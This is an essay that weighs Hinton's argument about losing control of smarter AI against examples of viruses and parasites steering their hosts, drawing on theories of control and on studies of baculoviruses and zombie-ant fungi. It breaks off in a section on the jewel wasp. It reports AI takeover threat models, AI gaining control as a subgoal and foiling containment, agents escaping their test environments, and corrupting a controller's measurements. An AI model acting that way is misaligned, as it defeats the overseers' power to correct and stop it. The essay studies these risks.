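# Whether viruses, parasites and other mindless systems control more intelligent beings, and what that implies for controlling AI

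## Hinton's question and the reply that viruses already control us

Geoffrey Hinton is a computer scientist whose research on neural networks helped to found modern artificial intelligence. He won the 2018 Turing Award, the main prize in computing, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. Since leaving Google in 2023, he has warned publicly that AI systems may become more intelligent than people and escape human control. In one argument, he asks how many cases anyone knows of in which a less intelligent thing controls a more intelligent one. He thinks there are very few, and he treats that as a reason to doubt that people will stay in control of machines more intelligent than themselves.

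Several critics have answered Hinton's question with examples. Some point to babies, pets, or leaders whose staff are brighter than they are. Others name things with no intelligence at all, such as viruses. During the covid-19 pandemic, offices emptied and borders closed across the world because of a virus with about 30,000 letters of genetic code. If that was control, then mindless things control intelligent ones all the time, and Hinton's question is easy to answer.

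### How Hinton has put the claim

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023), a paper from the Center for AI Safety, quotes Hinton as saying that there is "not a good track record" of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones. Hinton made the remark to the journalist Raffi Khatchadourian, who published it in *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker article of November 2015. Even then, Hinton made an exception for a baby controlling its mother. He did not yet consider the matter urgent. He has since said he used to think machines smarter than people were a long way off and wishes he had worried sooner.

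By December 2024 Hinton was worried. In an interview recorded in Stockholm on 6 December, which the Nobel Prize's website published as *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, he said that there are few examples of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones, and that the only good one he knew was a baby controlling its mother. He added that even those two do not differ much in intelligence, and that it took a lot of evolution to give the baby that control.

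Later that month, Hinton asked an interviewer on BBC Radio 4 how many examples they knew of "a more intelligent thing being controlled by a less intelligent thing". LBC, a British radio station, identified the programme as Today. Macao News (2024) reported his own answer as "very few". In the same interview he raised his estimate of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within thirty years from 10 per cent to as much as 20 per cent. Speaking to LBC, he used the question to challenge the hope that AI systems will remain tools that do what people want even when they are cleverer than people. He compared AI and humans to adults and three-year-olds. An adult who wanted a group of three-year-olds to hand over power, he said, would only have to promise them free candy for a week.

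In August 2025 Hinton made the exception central to his argument. At Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas, he called the mother and baby "the only model we have" of such control and proposed that developers copy it, as Rogelberg reported in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (2025). AI systems would then care for people as a mother cares for her child. When Zhao (2025) interviewed him that December, he still held that no other example existed, and described his proposal as only a few months old. He repeated the proposal on Canadian radio in February 2026, according to TechCentral.ie.

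On the Big Technology podcast in 2026, Hinton asked the question again with a wider gap in intelligence, this time requesting cases where "a much smarter thing is controlled by a much less smart thing". The host, Alex Kantrowitz, replied "Zero". The essay *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning* quotes the exchange up to that point. According to a rough, unofficial transcript called *Hinton Whistleblows*, the conversation then turned immediately to infants, cats and dogs, so Kantrowitz probably didn't mean "zero" as a final count.

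The claim took on more practical importance that year because AI agents had escaped from the closed environments where their developers were testing them and had done real damage outside. At that year's Ai4 convention, Hinton told Matt Egan of CNN that he did not believe people could keep control simply by outthinking such systems. In October he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). On 20 October, at the Starmus science festival in Tenerife, he returned to the example of the mother, who is far more capable than her child but whose behavior the child can determine by crying. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) gives the speech in Spanish. In November he and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano spoke at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, where the theme was again the loss of human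 control (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

The differences in wording matter for anyone who wants to refute him. "Not a good track record" and "very few examples" are claims about frequency, which one more example would hardly weaken. "The only model we have" is a stronger claim, which a single good counterexample would defeat. The essay on the podcast opens with a still stronger version, a challenge to name even one case, although Hinton has been naming one himself since 2015. The weaker claim that such cases are rare is the fairer one to test, and it is all his argument needs.

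### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent things.
2. AI systems will be more intelligent than people.
3. So people will probably not control AI systems.

"Intelligence" here means, roughly, the ability to understand a situation, learn from it and work out how to get something done, across many kinds of task. It is separate from physical strength. Hendrycks points out that tigers and gorillas are much stronger than people, yet their survival now depends entirely on what people decide. Hinton's comparisons are about understanding. At Starmus, he warned that machines might come to understand things the human brain cannot, much as rats will never understand prime numbers.

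Hinton has several reasons for the second premise. Neural networks can already do much that people once thought only people could do, and many copies of one network can learn from different data and then pool what they have learned, which brains cannot. In December 2024 he guessed that there was an even chance of AI smarter than people within four to nineteen years. By June 2026, Lichtenberg had summed up his view as "much smarter than us, and soon" in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* (2026). Such a system is usually called superintelligence, which Hinton defines as "smarter than people" in a Guardian interview reported in Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’* (2026).

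Hinton's argument relies on precedent. If nine restaurants out of ten have failed on a certain corner, the tenth will probably fail too, unless something sets it apart. People who reject his conclusion often say AI is different because people make it and so can build the control in. Hinton replies that programmers write the procedure by which a neural network learns, but what the finished network does comes from the data, and nobody wrote that part or knows exactly how it works. He thinks training a network is closer to raising a child than to writing code, and a parent has only rewards, punishments and a good example to work with.

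He also gives reasons why the precedents should hold. A system that can set its own intermediate goals will soon find that staying in operation and gaining control help with almost any task. MIT Sloan quotes him calling more control "a very good subgoal" for that reason. Hendrycks adds that a highly intelligent system with selfish goals could foresee and counteract people's attempts to contain it.

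Hinton is careful to say "probably" in the conclusion. He has called it crazy to say that AI will inevitably take over, and equally crazy to say that everything will be fine. He told the Guardian that nobody would board a bus with a one in ten chance of crashing, and he gives his numbers to convey that kind of risk.

### The coronavirus reply

In January 2025, a few weeks after the BBC interview, the Guardian published a letter from Rachel Withers. She answered Hinton with the example of the coronavirus, a "dumb" thing that drives the behaviour of intelligent human beings.

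A virus is a packet of genetic material in a coat made mostly of protein. It has no brain or nerves and cannot copy itself unaided. It has to enter the cells of a living thing, called its host, and those cells make the copies. A parasite is anything that lives in or on a host and harms it by taking what it needs, such as a tapeworm or a flea. Many biologists use the word only for animals and single-celled creatures, but in the broad sense viruses are parasites too.

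A virus is not an agent, so it does not literally "want" to spread, though people often say it does. An agent is a system that pursues goals and would act differently if its actions had different effects. Someone who walks to the shop for milk, finds it shut and goes on to the next one is an agent. Hendrycks contrasts this with radiation from a nuclear accident, which may spread but is not trying to and makes no plans against the people who clean it up. A system can also be intelligent without being an agent. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed AI systems of superior intelligence that would make predictions and give advice but not act on their own, and Hinton describes these as systems that are not agents.

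Unlike radiation, however, viruses evolve by natural selection. Natural selection requires only that the members of a population vary, that they pass on their features, and that some variants leave more copies than others. Suppose one strain of a cold virus makes people sneeze slightly more than another, and sneezing spreads it to more people. After enough rounds of infection, most colds will come from that strain. The process involves no plan, but the result looks designed to spread colds. On this point, Hendrycks quotes the biologist Leslie Orgel's remark that "evolution is cleverer than you are."

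The virus example is less silly than it may sound, but whether it succeeds depends largely on distinguishing harm, influence and control, which people often confuse in everyday speech. To harm something is to leave it worse off, as a slate does when it falls off a roof and breaks a man's arm. To influence something is to have any effect on how it behaves, whether or not anything aimed at that effect. Rain influences people when they put up umbrellas. Control requires more, at the least some state that the controller keeps bringing about. A driver controls a car in this sense because when a gust pushes it towards the verge, she notices and steers it back into its lane. A cold virus harms the woman who catches it and influences her, since she stays in bed, but it is much less obvious that it controls her.

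### Two uses of the same example

Withers's example can challenge the first premise. If coronaviruses control people, then perhaps so do influenza viruses, cold viruses and many other infections, and less intelligent things regularly control more intelligent ones. Then there is no poor track record to extrapolate from, and the conclusion loses its main support, though it might still be true for other reasons. Used this way, the example is reassuring, because people will be the less intelligent party in relation to AI, as viruses are in relation to people. If something with no intelligence can control a human being, a wide gap in intelligence does not rule out control, and people may manage to control an AI far more intelligent than they are.

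The same example can also support a much gloomier reading, in which people stand for themselves and the virus stands for whatever steers them. If a virus can change the lives of billions of people within a few months, people have less control over what they do than most of them assume, and they never had as much as they now fear losing. Nor would an AI system have to be more intelligent than people to steer them, since the virus did so without any intelligence. None of this is a reason to expect that people will control AI, and someone who accepts Hinton's conclusion could accept all of it.

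The two uses also require different claims about the virus. Anyone who wants to deny the first premise has to show that the virus controls people, because Hinton can grant that mindless things influence intelligent ones, as the weather does. To comfort someone who is worried about AI, it would have to be the kind of control that people want over AI, which includes being able to stop a system or redirect it. The gloomier use requires only that the virus have enough influence.

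## What separates control from influence

Whether Withers's coronavirus controls anyone depends on what control is, and people who have studied that question disagree. Shepherd (2013) complained in *The contours of control* that philosophers write about managerial control, guidance control, cognitive control and many other kinds but have no general account of control. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that writing on AI has the same gap, since many authors warn at length about losing control without first establishing what it is. Armies and companies have definitions, but these concern authority over staff and so don't help with a virus.

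A thermostat, a bullet and a cold virus all influence something, but people disagree about which of them control what they influence. The thermostat holds a room at 20 degrees by switching a heater on and off. The bullet drastically changes the man it hits. The virus keeps a woman in bed for two days.

### Wanting something and having a choice of states

In *Elbow Room* (1984), the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that A controls B if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants. By this definition, a boy flying a model aeroplane by radio controls it because he can make it climb, bank or land as he likes. If the rudder jams, he loses part of his control, because he can still make the plane climb but can no longer turn it.

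On this definition, a controller has to want something and be able to bring about a range of states rather than just one. Dennett thought that even a thermostat has a rudimentary sort of desire, provided that describing it that way helps to predict what it will do. But a thermostat set to 20 degrees can only bring the room to that temperature. The person who sets the dial can choose among temperatures, so it is more natural to say that she controls the room and uses the thermostat to do it. A bullet has no desires even in the loosest sense, and it can have only one kind of effect. The man who fired it could choose his target until he pulled the trigger, but had no control over the bullet afterwards. A cold virus is much like the bullet. It can make its host ill enough to stay in bed, but it could never make her take up chess or change her vote, though both are well within the normal range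 of things people do.

In later lectures on free will, Dennett added that causation is not control, because control needs feedback, which is information about the controlled thing's state that changes what the controller does next. This condition answers the argument some people make that the past controls them because it causes everything they do. A woman's childhood may explain why she is afraid of dogs, but it cannot respond to anything she does today. The bullet also fails the condition, because it flies the same way whether or not the man ducks, while a guided missile meets it by turning when its target turns.

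### Feedback without a mind

In 1948 the American mathematician Norbert Wiener founded a discipline based on feedback and named it cybernetics. In Chin and colleagues' summary, he saw control as using communication and feedback to regulate a system's behaviour towards a goal. A thermostat does this by comparing the room's temperature with its setting. If the sensor reads 18 degrees and the setting is 20, it switches the heater on until the room reaches 20. If someone opens a window, the room cools and the cycle starts again, although the thermostat has no information about windows. In 1956 Ashby, an English psychiatrist, described the same arrangement as a regulator that keeps certain variables within acceptable bounds. He called anything that threatens to push them out of those bounds, such as the open window, a disturbance.

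Neither Wiener nor Ashby required a controller to have a mind. For them, a thermostat is a controller even though someone else set it to 20 degrees, but a bullet is not. A virus would be a controller if its host's behaviour fed back to it and changed what it did next. Whether this happens is a question for biologists, but the idea is not absurd, because living things far simpler than people contain such feedback loops. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) reports that a single cell can keep the numbers of its various molecules fairly steady, and that how steady depends on how many signalling events it can use.

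### Intentions, and goals of one's own

Shepherd thinks control also requires an intention, or some other motivational state such as a desire, that represents what is to happen and helps to bring it about. A thermostat has no such state, so on his account the woman who set the dial is the one exercising control. A virus has no such state either, so his account rules it out as a controller whatever its effects.

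Intending a result and getting it is still not enough for control, as Shepherd shows with Frankie, a hopeless baseball player who shuts his eyes, swings as hard as he can and hits a home run. Frankie meant to hit one, and his intention caused the swing that produced it, but he would probably have missed if the ball had come in an inch higher or one mile an hour faster. Shepherd therefore measures control by holding the intention fixed, varying the circumstances and counting successes. In his example, Bill aims a dart at the bullseye in 100 different circumstances and hits it 11 times, so his degree of control over hitting it is 0.11. The degree depends on how close the dart has to land. Bill gets within an inch 46 times and within five inches 82 times, so he scores 0.46 and 0.82 by those looser standards.

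Requiring an intention for control would settle the virus question in Hinton's favour too easily. Even a parasite that moved its host around like a puppet would not count as controlling it, simply because the parasite has no mind. But Hinton asked about less intelligent things without requiring that they have any intelligence. Shepherd's way of measuring control does not depend on intention. Anyone who can name the state a parasite tends to produce can count how often the parasite produces it as conditions change.

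Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals" that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. Wanting the sun to rise is not control, because it would rise anyway, and neither is hoping to win a fair lottery, because hoping can't reliably produce a win. A thermostat doesn't meet the definition because people choose its temperature. Chin and colleagues call it a system, meaning something people use to reach their own goals.

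Chin and colleagues think many kinds of things can have goals, including companies, research communities and any AI system that behaves in a sufficiently goal-directed way, whether or not it is conscious. They also infer goals from behaviour when nobody has stated them, such as the field of mathematics' goal of finding new theorems. But they expect whatever is in control to give up goals it can no longer reach and take up others, as a man who cannot find a job may decide to retire early. A virus cannot do this, even if its behaviour is taken to show that it has the goal of spreading.

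Chin and colleagues' definition concerns whether people can still achieve their goals, and power over other things matters only as a means to that. Most discussions of losing control of AI are instead about whether people can constrain the AI system itself. Chin and colleagues give the example of a farmer who cannot cook and so goes hungry after a great harvest. They conclude that AI could make people lose control without anything else gaining it, because AI might do enough harm just by disrupting things. Similarly, the coronavirus pandemic kept millions of people from doing what they had planned in the spring of 2020. In that sense they lost some control over their lives, but that does not mean the virus gained it.

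### Why a controller needs enough responses

Ashby used a counting argument to work out how many different responses a controller needs. Suppose a gardener wants her greenhouse at the same temperature every day, but she has to deal with nine kinds of weather and her roof vent has only three positions. Assume that, for any one vent position, each kind of weather gives a different temperature. She will have to use at least one position for three or more kinds of weather, so she will get at least three different temperatures over the year, however she matches the vent to the weather. To get the same temperature every day, she would need at least nine positions.

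This is the law of requisite variety, where variety means the number of distinct possibilities. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives it in the form

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

in which V(E) is the variety of the outcomes, V(D) that of the disturbances and V(R) that of the responses, all as logarithms, and K is the variety that passive buffering absorbs. For the greenhouse without buffering, log₂ 9 is about 3.17 and log₂ 3 about 1.585. The difference is again 1.585, the logarithm of three outcomes. Double glazing would be a buffer. It might make a drizzly day and an overcast one give the same temperature, in which case the assumption fails and the gardener can manage with fewer positions.

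Chin and colleagues add that only the responses a controller will actually make count. A heater powerful enough for a blizzard won't help in one if its owner has set it never to run at full power. Timing matters too, since a thermostat that took one reading a year would fail however powerful its heater was. They also cite a 1970 theorem by Conant and Ashby that a good regulator must contain a model of what it regulates. The model need only cover what matters for the task, so a thermostat's model can consist of a single fact, that the heater warms the room.

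Control does not require the controller to be more intelligent than what it controls. A prison guard does not have to outwit the inmates at everything, because the walls remove most of what they could try. The greenhouse is an easier case in one respect, because the gardener knows in advance the nine kinds of weather she will face, while a prisoner may be looking for a method the guard has not planned for.

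### How much a controller has to know

A controller also needs information, and Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd worked out how much it is worth. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, start from entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If a system has possible states x with probabilities p(x), its entropy in bits is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Holding something in a particular state makes that state less uncertain, so a controller can be assessed by how much entropy, or uncertainty, it removes. Making a fair coin always land heads, for example, reduces the entropy of its toss from one bit to zero.

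Engineers distinguish two ways of going about it. A closed-loop controller uses feedback. An open-loop controller acts without looking, like a sprinkler on a timer that waters the lawn at six every morning, rain or no rain. Engineers are happy to call both of them control, which Dennett in his later lectures would not have allowed. Touchette and Lloyd proved that

ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X;C)

The left side is the entropy that a feedback controller removes in one action. The first term on the right, the open-loop term, is the most that any controller with the same set of actions could remove without taking a reading. The last term, the mutual information, is how much the controller's reading reduces uncertainty about the system. Each bit of information therefore lets the controller remove at most one extra bit of entropy. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*,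 a longer paper by Touchette and Lloyd, specifies that the open-loop term is a maximum over every possible starting distribution. This matters because a reading narrows the set of possibilities the controller faces, and its actions may work better or worse on that narrower set.

Their example is a single bit, such as a light switch that is equally likely to be on or off. The controller has to turn it off, and can only flip the switch or leave it alone. If it acts without looking, the switch is still equally likely to be on or off, so the open-loop maximum, the most entropy it can remove without a sensor, is zero. With a perfect sensor, the controller flips the switch only when the reading is "on", and the switch always ends up off. The reading carried one bit of information and the controller removed one bit of entropy, which is the most the bound allows.

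Suppose instead that the sensor is wrong 11 per cent of the time. The controller then does the wrong thing 11 per cent of the time, and the switch ends up on in those cases. The remaining entropy is

−0.11 log₂ 0.11 − 0.89 log₂ 0.89 ≈ 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.50 bit

The switch began with one bit of uncertainty, so the controller has removed about half a bit. The reading also provided about half a bit, because a sensor that is right almost nine times in ten gives only half as much information as a perfect one.

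If a sensor is always wrong and the controller trusts its readings, the controller leaves the switch alone when it is on and flips it when it is off, so the switch always ends up on. The controller has removed the whole bit of entropy but missed its target every time. Reducing uncertainty is therefore not the same as control, and Touchette and Lloyd call it only a prerequisite. The bullet also shows the difference, because it makes it certain that the man will fall down, whatever he was about to do next, and needs no information about him to do so. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) reports that other researchers have extended the bound to a wider class of cost functions, so the bound is less tied to entropy than it seems to be.

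The inequality has no term for intelligence. A simple controller with a good sensor may do everything its few actions allow, but even a brilliant one can do no more than the sprinkler if it cannot observe what it is controlling. The controlled party's intelligence can still matter, because a clever party can corrupt the controller's measurements. For example, a boy who holds the thermometer against a lamp to stay home from school reduces what his mother knows about his temperature.

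### Whether outsiders can only perturb

Some social theorists deny that anyone controls a complex system from outside. Chin and colleagues discuss a recent version of this view by Watson and Brezovec (2025), who build on the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann. They argue that a political system or a public debate reproduces itself according to its own logic. An outsider can disturb the system but can't command it, because its own workings determine what happens next. Watson and Brezovec call control a fantasy and instead recommend "attunement", which means interventions that fit the system's existing logic. If a person is a system of this sort, then no bullet, virus or employer controls her.

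Hinton would then be right that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. But more intelligent things would have no better record, because nothing has ever controlled anything of that kind.

Chin and colleagues reply that Watson and Brezovec's alternative to control is very nearly control, because an outsider who watches how a system works, shapes its conditions and nudges it towards a result is doing what controllers do. A delivery company gets parcels delivered on time by setting its drivers' routes and paying a bonus for reaching a delivery target, without moving their hands on the steering wheel. Chin and colleagues think the dispute is partly about framing, but they want to keep the word "control" because without it we could not distinguish someone who can steer a system towards her goals from someone who cannot.

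I think that reply succeeds, and Touchette and Lloyd's work on chaos shows why.

Touchette and Lloyd simulated a simple equation whose value jumps about without ever settling. The value could in principle stay at about 0.7355, but the slightest error carries it away from there. A controller that adjusts the equation without measuring its current value only adds to the disorder. In their words, it "merely acts as a perturbation". A controller that can measure the value acts only when the value drifts close to 0.7355, and then makes a small adjustment in proportion to the error. In the simulation, this held the value near that point from step 50 to step 150, and the chaos returned as soon as they switched the controller off. Both controllers make the same kind of adjustment, but the informed one also has a target and a measurement of the current value.

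### Steering a strong system by disturbing it

A small push can also move something much stronger than whoever is pushing, if the stronger party is trying to keep something constant. William Powers, an American engineer who turned to psychology, demonstrated this with two rubber bands. The demonstration is part of his perceptual control theory, which holds that people act to keep what they perceive close to an internal standard. *Control blindness* (Willett, Marken and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of someone in a shower who keeps the water comfortable even when other people's use of the taps changes the pressure.

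*Do it yourself* (Runkel, 2003) describes the demonstration for readers to try. Two people knot two identical rubber bands together, and each hooks a finger through one end, so that the knot hangs above a dot on the table. One person, the controller, has to keep the knot over the dot while the other, the experimenter, slowly moves his end around. When he pulls back or moves in, she has to do the same by an equal amount, because the bands are identical and the knot stays over the dot only if the two fingers are equally far from it on opposite sides.

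The experimenter's finger therefore determines where the controller's finger goes. If he wants her to trace a circle, he traces one himself. He has to pull as hard as she does, but stretching a rubber band takes little effort, so a child could lead a weightlifter's hand around the table. The weightlifter's own muscles move her arm, and being stronger does not help her, because she uses her strength to keep the knot where she wants it.

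The child has almost no power over the knot. If the controller holds her finger still and the experimenter pulls his end back six inches, the knot moves three inches. When she is controlling the knot, the same pull hardly moves it. Runkel treats this as a test for control. If a push has exactly the effect that physics predicts for an uncontrolled object, nothing is controlling the object. Something may be controlling it if the effect is much smaller, but simpler explanations need to be ruled out first.

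Onlookers are bad at telling what someone is controlling. Willett and colleagues showed a video of the task to about a hundred visitors at university open days, and none could say what the person at the other end of the band was trying to do. In an online sample, 13 per cent of those new to the demonstration got it right. Others thought he was drawing something, such as a map of Crete or two kangaroos boxing. So seeing one party move whenever another moves is not enough to tell who is controlling what.

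In Runkel's version, the experimenter moves his finger at random, so he has no place in mind for the weightlifter's hand and only influences it. If he does have a place in mind, watches where her hand goes and corrects his own movements until it gets there, he controls it by Wiener's, Dennett's and Shepherd's definitions, at least over the small area the bands can reach. MindReadings' online game *Behavioral Control* works the same way. The player is a sheepdog, and a stray sheep tries to keep a shoot of grass between itself and the dog. The player can bring the sheep back to the herd by moving left or right, and the sheep still keeps the grass between them about as well as it did when the dog stood still.

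The experimenter's control over her finger is narrow, however. He cannot use it to move the knot off the dot, because she is working to keep it there, and it fails if he moves faster than she can react. She can also end it at any time by letting go, or loosen it by changing where she wants the knot. Runkel suggests having her move the knot slowly around the dot instead of holding it still, and then her finger no longer mirrors the experimenter's. If both people try to hold the knot, each over a different dot a quarter of an inch apart, they pull harder and harder until a band breaks. MindReadings warns that such conflict is likely whenever one party tries to control another without regard to the other's goals. This kind of control lasts only while the stronger party cares about what the weaker one disturbs, so it is most secure when the stronger party cannot stop caring.

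A last example comes from a post on the Alignment Forum by tsvibt (2022). Someone sets a thermostat to 90 degrees Fahrenheit and also switches on a small air conditioner in the window. The room still gets hot, but the more powerful the air conditioner is, the harder the furnace has to work. The air conditioner has a marked effect on the furnace and almost none on the temperature. It influences the furnace but doesn't control it, because it runs the same way however much fuel the furnace burns. A tenant who wanted to run up the landlord's fuel bill, and who read the meter every night before adjusting the air conditioner, would be controlling the furnace.

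### Five tests of control

From here on, control means influence that reliably brings a system into a target state and corrects for disturbances. No author cited above requires everything the others do, but five tests cover all their requirements.

1. Difference made. Without the controller, the system would have done something else. All the accounts require this, and Chin and colleagues make it explicit by excluding foregone conclusions.

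2. Target. There is some state that the influence tends to produce. Dennett requires a want, though he is easygoing about what counts as one, Shepherd requires an intention or something like it, and Chin and colleagues require a goal that its owner has set. For Wiener and Ashby the setting on a dial is enough. So as not to exclude viruses by definition, the test accepts a target that comes from a goal, from design or from natural selection. It does require naming the target in advance. The blog Slate Star Codex, reviewing Powers's main book, imagines someone taking away Lenin's pen and paper to see whether he makes up for it with some other communist activity. If he does not, a theorist can always say that Lenin was really after status, and then no result could count against the theory.

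3. Feedback. Information about the system's state changes what the controller does next. Wiener, Powers, Chin and colleagues and the later Dennett require it. Shepherd counts successes without asking for feedback by name, and Touchette and Lloyd accept open-loop control as a lesser kind.

4. Robustness. The target state still comes about when circumstances change, and when the system resists. Ashby, Powers, Shepherd and Chin and colleagues all require success under changing circumstances. Resistance is the harder part, because an opponent can look for the disturbance that the controller has no answer to.

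5. Range. The controller can bring about many different states of the system. This is Dennett's requirement in *Elbow Room*, and it is close to what Touchette and Lloyd mean by a perfectly controllable system, in which some available action leads with certainty to each possible final state.

All five come in degrees. A thermostat with a big enough heater does well on the first four but badly on range, because it has only one target temperature until somebody changes the setting. A bullet makes a difference but has none of the other four, since the shooter chose the target. A cold virus also makes a difference, and natural selection may have given it the target of making more copies of itself in more people. But a woman who stays in bed for two days meets fewer people to infect, so the virus was probably not selected to keep her there. And if she takes an aspirin and goes to work, the virus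 has no way to detect that she has left and send her back to bed.

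## How parasites change the behaviour of animals

Some parasites benefit greatly from changes in their hosts' behaviour. Caterpillars infected with a certain virus climb to the treetops before they die, and rain washes the virus down onto leaves that other caterpillars will eat. Biologists call a change like this host manipulation if natural selection favoured it because it helps the parasite spread. A change that comes only from illness or the host's immune response is a by-product, even if the parasite benefits.

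It is often hard to tell whether a parasite is manipulating its host or just making it ill. A rabbit with worms may run slowly and be caught by a fox. This helps the worms if they need to get into a fox to breed, but almost any illness would slow a rabbit down. In 1995 the parasitologist Robert Poulin proposed four criteria for recognising manipulation. The change in behaviour should be complex, look designed for its purpose, have evolved independently in several lineages of hosts or parasites, and improve the parasite's chances of surviving and reproducing. The rabbit's slowness may help the worms reproduce, but it is a fairly simple change and shows little sign of design.

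### A virus gene and climbing caterpillars

The treetop virus is a baculovirus, one of a family that can infect more than 800 species of insect, according to *Viral- and fungal-mediated behavioral manipulation of hosts*. A caterpillar swallows the virus with its food. The virus's protective casing dissolves in the gut, where the virus infects cells before spreading through the body. *Baculoviruses* reports that by the end of the infection, a milligram of caterpillar can contain more than ten million packets of virus. Viral enzymes turn the dead caterpillar to liquid, releasing the packets.

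Healthy gypsy moth caterpillars spend the day in bark crevices or in the soil, where birds are less likely to find them, and climb at night to feed. Shortly before it dies, an infected caterpillar climbs to the top of its tree and stays there. The German name for the condition, *Wipfelkrankheit* (treetop disease), is more than a century old, but nobody knew what caused the climbing.

In *A Gene for an Extended Phenotype*, Hoover, Grove and colleagues (2011) suspected a single viral gene, egt. It carries the instructions for an enzyme that disables the caterpillar's moulting hormone by attaching a sugar to it. Caterpillars normally stop eating to moult, but with the hormone disabled they keep eating and grow larger than usual, which gives the virus more tissue to multiply in.

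To test their idea, Hoover and colleagues infected caterpillars with six versions of the virus. Two were natural strains with a working egt gene. Two had a foreign gene inserted in the middle of egt, which stopped it from working. The researchers made the last two by restoring a working copy of egt to a virus with a broken one. Breaking a gene can damage a virus in other ways, but if restoring egt brings back the climbing, other damage cannot explain why the climbing stopped. Another group of caterpillars received an injection without the virus. Each caterpillar lived alone in a tall plastic bottle with food at the bottom and a mesh lining to climb.

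Caterpillars infected with any of the four viruses that had a working egt gene died high up in the bottle. Those whose virus had a broken egt behaved in much the same way until the last stage of the infection, when they went back down and died at the bottom. The experiment is unusually good evidence that egt affected where the caterpillars died, because the researchers removed the gene and put it back while the rest of the infection went on.

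How egt does this is less clear. Hoover and colleagues mention that low levels of moulting hormone might leave the caterpillars less ill, so that they keep looking for leaves for longer. *Parasitic Manipulation of Host Behaviour* reports a similar experiment on another moth, the beet armyworm, in which egt prolonged the caterpillars' lives. Caterpillars infected with a virus that lacked the gene died before they reached the age at which the others climbed. In that species, then, egt may only keep the caterpillar alive until something else makes it climb.

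The egt gene doesn't have the same effect in every virus, either. Almost all baculoviruses of moths and butterflies have it, but removing it from two of them left the caterpillars' behaviour unchanged, according to *High-resolution analysis of baculovirus-induced host manipulation in the domestic silkworm, Bombyx mori*. In those two viruses a different gene, ptp, makes infected caterpillars roam more, and removing ptp from one of the viruses reduced the roaming but not the climbing. Natural selection may well have favoured egt mainly because bigger caterpillars produce more virus, with climbing as an extra benefit in some species.

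Whatever the mechanism, these experiments provide no evidence that the virus responds to where the caterpillar is. In that respect it is like the sprinkler on a timer. In Hoover's bottles, the infected caterpillars climbed a mesh that led to a plastic ceiling, even though there were no leaves below for the virus to fall on.

### A fungus that stays out of the ant's brain

The fungus *Ophiocordyceps* is famous for making "zombie ants". An infected carpenter ant leaves its nest, climbs a plant, bites into a leaf and dies with its jaws locked. *Robust manipulation of the behavior of Drosophila melanogaster by a fungal pathogen* describes how the fungus then consumes the ant's tissue and grows a fruiting body from behind the ant's head. Hoover and colleagues note that conditions in the canopy are right for the fungus to produce spores and scatter them towards new hosts.

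The fungus enters the ant as single cells, which multiply in its body cavity for two to three weeks. *Parasite networks may be key to host manipulation* infers from this that the ant begins to climb once the fungus has reached a suitable stage of growth and spread far enough through the body. If that is right, the fungus has some information about its own numbers. It may have none about where the ant is, and the ant could be on the wrong plant.

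Fredericksen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Three-dimensional visualization and a deep-learning model reveal complex fungal parasite networks*, examined ants of the species *Camponotus castaneus* at the time of manipulation. They found fungal cells throughout the body but none in the brain, where many people would expect to find such a fungus. They used an electron microscope to photograph very thin slices of the ants, stacked the pictures into three-dimensional images and trained a neural network to distinguish fungal cells from ant cells. David Hughes, one of the team, told NIGMS, the American institute that funds basic medical research, that connected fungal cells formed a network around the muscle fibres of the legs and jaws. Some of the cells had sent threads into the muscles.

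*Behavioral mechanisms and morphological symptoms of zombie ants dying from fungal infection*, an earlier study of ants caught while biting, also found no fungus in the brain, though fungal cells surrounded it and filled much of the head. The jaw muscles had wasted away. The fungus lay between the muscle fibres and not inside them, so the two studies differ on how far it gets into the muscle. The researchers also filmed six living ants after the bite. Their legs twitched now and then, but they did not react when an ant of another species approached, whereas healthy ants on their trails attack strangers. Some ants seemed to survive in this state for up to six hours.

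Fredericksen and colleagues' images don't establish that the fungus moves the ant's legs and jaws directly, without involving the brain. The fungus could be using its network around a muscle to feed, and a still picture cannot show which cells made the leg move. Walking up a plant also takes coordination among six legs, which an ant's nervous system already provides. In *'Zombie ant' brains left intact by fungal parasite* (2017), Hughes mentions earlier evidence that the fungus may alter the brain chemically from outside. He suggests that the fungus may preserve the brain so that the ant can live long enough to bite, and says that more research is needed on how much the fungus controls the brain.

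Other fungi with similar effects do enter the brain. *Mechanisms behind the Madness* contrasts *Ophiocordyceps* with a group of fungi that invade the brains of living flies, aphids and grasshoppers. One of these, *Entomophthora muscae*, makes fruit flies climb before they die. *Neural mechanisms of parasite-induced summiting behavior in ‘zombie’ Drosophila* found its cells packed into one region of the brain, in a consistent pattern across flies, but did not establish whether the pattern is related to the climbing. So even when the parasite is in the brain, nobody can yet trace the steps by which it changes the host's behaviour.

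### The wasp that leads a cockroach by the antenna

Unlike the other parasites here, the jewel wasp acts on her host from outside, guided by an insect's eyes and brain. She is a parasitoid, an insect whose young each eat and kill a single host as they grow. Her host is the American cockroach, which is larger than she is, and her larva needs it alive for several days.

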